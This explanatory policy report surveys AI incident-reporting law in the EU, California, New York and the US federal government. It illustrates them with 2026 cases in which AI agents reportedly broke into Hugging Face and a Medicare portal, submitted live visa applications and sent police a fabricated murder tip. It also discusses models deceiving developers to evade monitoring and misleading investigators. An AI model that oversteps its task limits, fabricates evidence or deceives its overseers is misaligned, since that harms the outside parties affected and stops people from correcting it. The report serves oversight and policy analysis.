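The EU's AI Act has separate reporting rules for two groups, the first being providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Under Article 73, these providers must report a "serious incident" to the national authority that enforces product rules. Sidhu and colleagues list what makes an incident serious: a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the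 environment. A provider has two days to report a disruption of infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for anything else.

Nobody has to meet those deadlines yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

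The second group is the developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. They must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. This duty began in August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that ignore it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others have signed a code of practice that sets specific deadlines for these reports, including five days for serious cybersecurity breaches.

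California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of frontier models. It requires them to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone accesses, alters or copies a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
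4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that only the fourth kind of incident can count before anyone is harmed.

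New York's RAISE Act originally set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Legislators amended it to use California's definition, but with a shorter reporting deadline. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Matias and Zhang, a new state agency called DIGIT will monitor incidents and enforce the law.

| Rule | What developers or providers must report | To whom | Deadline after discovery | In force in December 2026 |
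|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents | National authorities | 2, 10 or 15 days | No |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the code | Yes |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are in imminent danger | Yes |
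| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | DIGIT | 72 hours | No |

All of these reports go to officials. Allmendinger and colleagues note that the EU's rules for high-risk systems do not require a report to the public. California exempts its reports from public-records requests and will publish anonymised summaries from 2027. None of the reporting duties in the table requires a developer to tell the organisation whose computers its agent has entered.

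### The Hugging Face breach under two laws

OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, which the company disclosed on 21 July 2026, had different results under the two laws in force. California officials said the breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, according to GovAI's September policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

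California's answer seems to follow from the wording of SB 53, so the gap is in the law itself and not in how officials read it. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth category comes closest, since models that leave a test environment have got around their developer's controls. But that category also requires that the model deceive its developer and that the catastrophic risk be materially higher.

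An earlier bill, SB 1047 by state senator Scott Wiener, might have covered the breach. It would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and later signed the narrower SB 53, also by Wiener, who told Pho that the original draft would have been the better choice.

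OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but a month after disclosing the breach it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company said the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

The EU did better in this case because its code covers cybersecurity breaches even when no one is injured. But GovAI finds that the EU does not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learned. OpenAI's public statement gave Anthropic a warning about its own tests, which a notice to the EU would not have done.

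### Event, detection and notification

Three other cases from 2026 show where the time went between an incident and a warning.

The OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal in June, but the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Fischer and Presta reported that OpenAI waited a month to disclose the break-in, which suggests that it discovered it in about August. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

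On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed several unintended actions by models it was testing. One model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form but submitted applications through the State Department's live website. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model submitted one application in May and 19 in August. The applications were incomplete, and the department had processed none of them when they came to light.

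In the other case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. It sent an invented tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The police had marked the tip as spam and did not investigate it. They criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

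| Incident | Event | Detection | Notification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | By 21 July | By 21 July | Public on 21 July; EU authorities by 18 September |
| Medicare breach | June | About August | Australian government in September |
| Visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | By 9 October | US government by 9 October |
| False police tip | 18 July | Late September | Police in early October |

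*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) uses the police tip as an example of how one incident can have several clocks. Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew of the tip, which went unnoticed for about ten weeks. The police heard of it within roughly two weeks of its discovery. If SB 53 had covered the tip, Anthropic could have met the 15-day deadline and still told the police more than two months after the event.

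The deadlines in these laws start when a company discovers an incident. They would have helped in the Medicare case, where OpenAI apparently waited a month to report, but they don't make companies detect incidents sooner. A company that monitors its agents less closely may even have fewer reports to file. To speed up detection, a law would have to require monitoring or regular searches of old records, like the search that found the Claude break-ins.

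Earlier detection would also have prevented harm in the visa case. About three months passed between the first application and the other 19. If someone had noticed the first one, Anthropic could have fixed the test before August.

After these discoveries, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". It also briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

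### An order without a rule

*Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the visa applications led to the first action by the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force on AI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI. On 9 October the task force told companies that they "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm.

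*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) describes the threatened consequences as unspecified. The administration that made the statement had rejected new AI safeguards and preferred to rely on existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argued that making developers pay for harm would work better than new rules.

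A company that wanted to comply would still have had to work out what to disclose. The task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting. It put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, in charge of building a reporting system to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

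### Control incidents and control near misses

The next day, the US agencies NIST, CISA and NSA (the National Security Agency, which handles signals intelligence) published definitions that companies could use. The definitions are in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance for organisations that train or test highly capable agents.

A *control incident* occurs when an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and these compromise the operator's limits on the task, whether explicit or implicit, or the measures meant to keep humans in charge. An event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company. A *control near miss* is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

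An ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its data, whereas a control incident originates with an AI system. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network. The visa applications were probably only a control incident, since the State Department said its systems had never been compromised.

The police tip is a harder case. Anthropic had told Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it had not ruled out filling in forms. Inventing evidence in a murder case surely breaks an implicit limit. It is less clear whether a tip that ended up as spam was "significant", and under voluntary guidance the company would decide.

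If an engineer found that a supposedly isolated test machine was online, but no agent had yet used the connection, that would probably count as a near miss, though a much less dramatic one. Neither the EU's definition nor most of California's would cover it.

This definition helps find unknown threats because it does not list methods or types of damage. For example, people could recognise that an agent filing visa applications had left its task without having a category for that behaviour. But the definition depends on the operator having set limits, so an agent that does unexpected harm while staying within them might not count.

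It also leaves out much of AI security risk. If an attacker directs the agent, for example through prompt injection, the guidance does not treat the agent's actions as the primary cause of a control incident. The spying campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 would be a cybersecurity incident because people directed Claude's work on the break-ins. Michael's reporting system should cover such cases if it includes hacks and jailbreaks as planned.

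On detection, the guidance advises companies to watch for unexpected activity and to check that their monitors work. This check matters because Anthropic found that some of its new monitors would have missed the worst of the Claude break-ins. On notification, the guidance has separate practices for coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information with the public. It also recommends that companies set up channels for outsiders to report incidents to them, because a victim is sometimes the first to notice an agent and would otherwise have to find someone at the right company who will listen.

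The agencies still have basic questions to settle. On 2 November NIST published IR 8621, a report on a workshop it held in May with more than 400 participants. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), future work includes revising its guidelines for responding to cybersecurity incidents, improving how companies collect evidence and share information, and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users.

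### From threats to leniency

At a White House meeting on 12 November, task force officials suggested that federal agencies limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for the next 12 months or longer. They reasoned that the old standards for taking action against companies might be out of date and might discourage them from sharing important information. This account comes from an anonymous official quoted by the Chinese financial site 金融界 (2026) in *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* ("White House calls for looser liability to encourage AI companies to report security incidents"). The site describes the suggestion as a reversal of the October position.

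Hoefer observes that a candid report may state what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Those details would help another developer prevent the same failure, but they would also help a plaintiff or prosecutor build a case. Eastland reports that few precedents establish who must pay when an agent causes damage, since both the developer and the user shape what the agent does. A company's lawyers might therefore advise it to write as little as possible.

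A general limit on penalties would protect even a company that hid an incident, unless agencies made the limit depend on prompt reporting. Aviation's protection for people who report is narrower, covering only inadvertent violations reported within ten days. A federal agency also cannot promise that victims will not sue. If companies fear private lawsuits most, leniency from regulators might change little, and only legislation could keep the contents of a report from being used in court.

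### Whether to widen the duties

GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of incidents that are serious enough, and a trial of "safe harbor" protection for companies that report early and candidly. Under its proposals, developers would have to plan how to fix a failure, someone would check that they had fixed it, and the lessons would be shared with the rest of the industry.

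Two of GovAI's less prominent proposals could greatly improve early warning. One is to specify which data developers must keep. Anthropic could look for old break-ins only because it still had the transcripts. The other is to make it easier to identify which agent took a given action. Claude left the name and contact fields of the police form blank, so the department had no obvious way to trace the tip to Anthropic.

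Including near misses would produce far more reports, which could overwhelm officials without trained staff and a way of sorting them. The number alone does not make the idea impractical, since experts at the US aviation system read thousands of reports a month. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, list the triage of incident information among the choices that will shape California's system for years. They also say the state needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. New York and Illinois have both followed California's approach, so a weakness in it could spread.

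A more difficult objection is that mandatory reports may be useless. A company that could be penalised for not reporting and sued over what it discloses can file a report that satisfies the law but contains nothing useful. Matias and Zhang argue that the RAISE Act gives some organisations an incentive to avoid reporting, and that no standards exist for describing or analysing AI incidents. They recommend making reports cheaper to file and setting strict rules on conflicts of interest. They also warn that training by trial and error can reward models for misleading testers and investigators, a problem for which science has no reliable solution. An investigator who relies on an AI agent's account of its actions could therefore reach the wrong conclusion.

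Independent investigation would help with reports that lack detail, since an investigator can ask for what a company left out. But it is expensive and slow, and would make sense for perhaps a few cases a year. For the rest, a long narrative written by lawyers would be less useful than a short compulsory form with a few facts that officials can check, such as the dates of the event, its detection and each notification.

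### Open models and slow harms

The American laws cover developers based largely on how much computing power they used to train a model. Matias and Zhang object that an agent's danger also depends on its autonomy, the tools it can use and where it is deployed. The adaptive worm built in Toronto used publicly available models. If criminals released something similar, the models' developers might see nothing to report. Matias and Zhang would therefore extend reporting to other companies between a model's developer and its users.

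This would cover more incidents, and a business that runs an open-weight model can file a report. But criminals who run the same model will not report their own attacks, so the report would have to come from the victim, who may not know that AI was involved.

Other harms have no single event to report. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, show signs of risk for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT may not have caused these problems, but if it made them slightly worse for many of these users, each conversation could look unremarkable. California's law applies a "single incident" test and has no provision for adding up small harms across conversations.

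The researchers built an alternative set of eight criteria and tried it on ten incidents. The criteria can combine small incidents that share a cause, as EU rules for banks' computer failures already do. With incidents combined, the criteria captured both psychological harm from chatbots and non-consensual deepfakes, which had peaked at about 6,700 images an hour. The criteria also cover a few dangerous events, such as the theft of a model's weights, before any harm is confirmed. This copies the international health rules, which require countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

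The framework put five of the ten incidents in its top category, for international coordination, and two in a lower category, for alerts. It discarded the other three, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. That result is hard to accept from an early-warning system, and it shows how much the outcome depends on the order of the questions. The researchers also found that their severity scale had no good way to rate distress or dependence.

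For continuing harms, they propose setting a tolerated level and raising an alarm when the rate changes abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses. Suppose a chatbot has 700 million weekly users and 0.07% of them, or 490,000, show warning signs. An alarm set at 0.10% would go off when the number reached 700,000, even if no single conversation qualified as an incident. The method would work only if companies measured the same thing in the same way, which they do not yet do. It also treats the starting level as normal, which nobody has established.

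### Four incidents in 307

US companies listed on a stock exchange must tell investors about important risks, so general business law might already bring AI incidents into the open. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) tested how often this happens.

They began with 1,389 incidents from the AI Incident Database dated between 2019 and 2026. They removed those that involved private or foreign companies, unnamed people, or organisations they could not identify with confidence. This left 307 incidents at 21 companies, with Alphabet and Meta accounting for more than half. They then searched each company's annual, quarterly and special filings for the 12 months after the incident and recorded the most specific statement they found.

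| Most specific statement in the filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| A legal consequence of the incident | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about a similar technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Only 84 of the 278 statements addressed, even in general terms, both the technology and the kind of harm in question. The companies tended to give details when an incident had led to a large loss or formal legal action. Zillow, a property company, reported a financial effect of about $304 million, and General Motors reported one of about $478 million for its self-driving subsidiary Cruise.

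The result held up in two checks. When the researchers left out the five companies with the most incidents, 92.5% of the rest still had neither a specific statement nor a legal consequence in the filings. Searching 24 months of filings instead of 12 did not change the overall figure. However, the sample is limited to incidents that had already become public and that the researchers could link to a listed company. The result also does not show whether anyone broke the law, since not every incident matters to investors.

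The study also left out most of the companies behind the 2026 agent incidents because they did not file reports with the securities regulator. Allmendinger and colleagues found that OpenAI, which did not file, was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. Anthropic applied for a stock market listing in October 2026, so its later filings will have to cover risks that matter to its investors, but these would probably not include a false tip to the police.

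In their own larger study, companies' filings had covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society such as disinformation. Allmendinger and colleagues also cite research in which injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. Disclosure can therefore change what companies do, provided the law specifies the harm. US law does this for serious cybersecurity incidents, which have their own item on the form that listed companies use to report important events, but has no equivalent for AI.

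### Proposals for a national system

Several groups want the US government to collect incident reports itself. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, proposed combining mandatory reports from companies with a voluntary channel and one for the public, and creating an independent agency to investigate the most significant cases. This system would suit the incidents of 2026 fairly well. Mandatory reporting would cover known kinds of incident, such as break-ins. An official who received something unusual, such as an automated visa application, could use the public channel without knowing which law applied.

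*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) focuses on national security. It would treat frontier AI development as a "security-critical" sector, like civilian nuclear power and aviation, and legally require incident reporting after deployment. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents. The uses it lists for incident reports include discovering new risks, preventing repeat incidents and estimating insurance costs.

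The industry also sees advantages in better information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* calls for promptly notifying the people who can act. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, argued that careful companies also have a self-interested reason to support a national incident database. Without good government statistics, he said, the public will blame the whole industry for the harm done by its least responsible member.

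US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have introduced the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would set expectations for reporting serious incidents, according to RadarFirst, which sells incident-management software. Until such a law passes, a US developer whose agent enters someone else's system without injuring anyone has a White House demand and voluntary guidance to follow, but no federal law written for AI incidents specifies whom to tell or by when.
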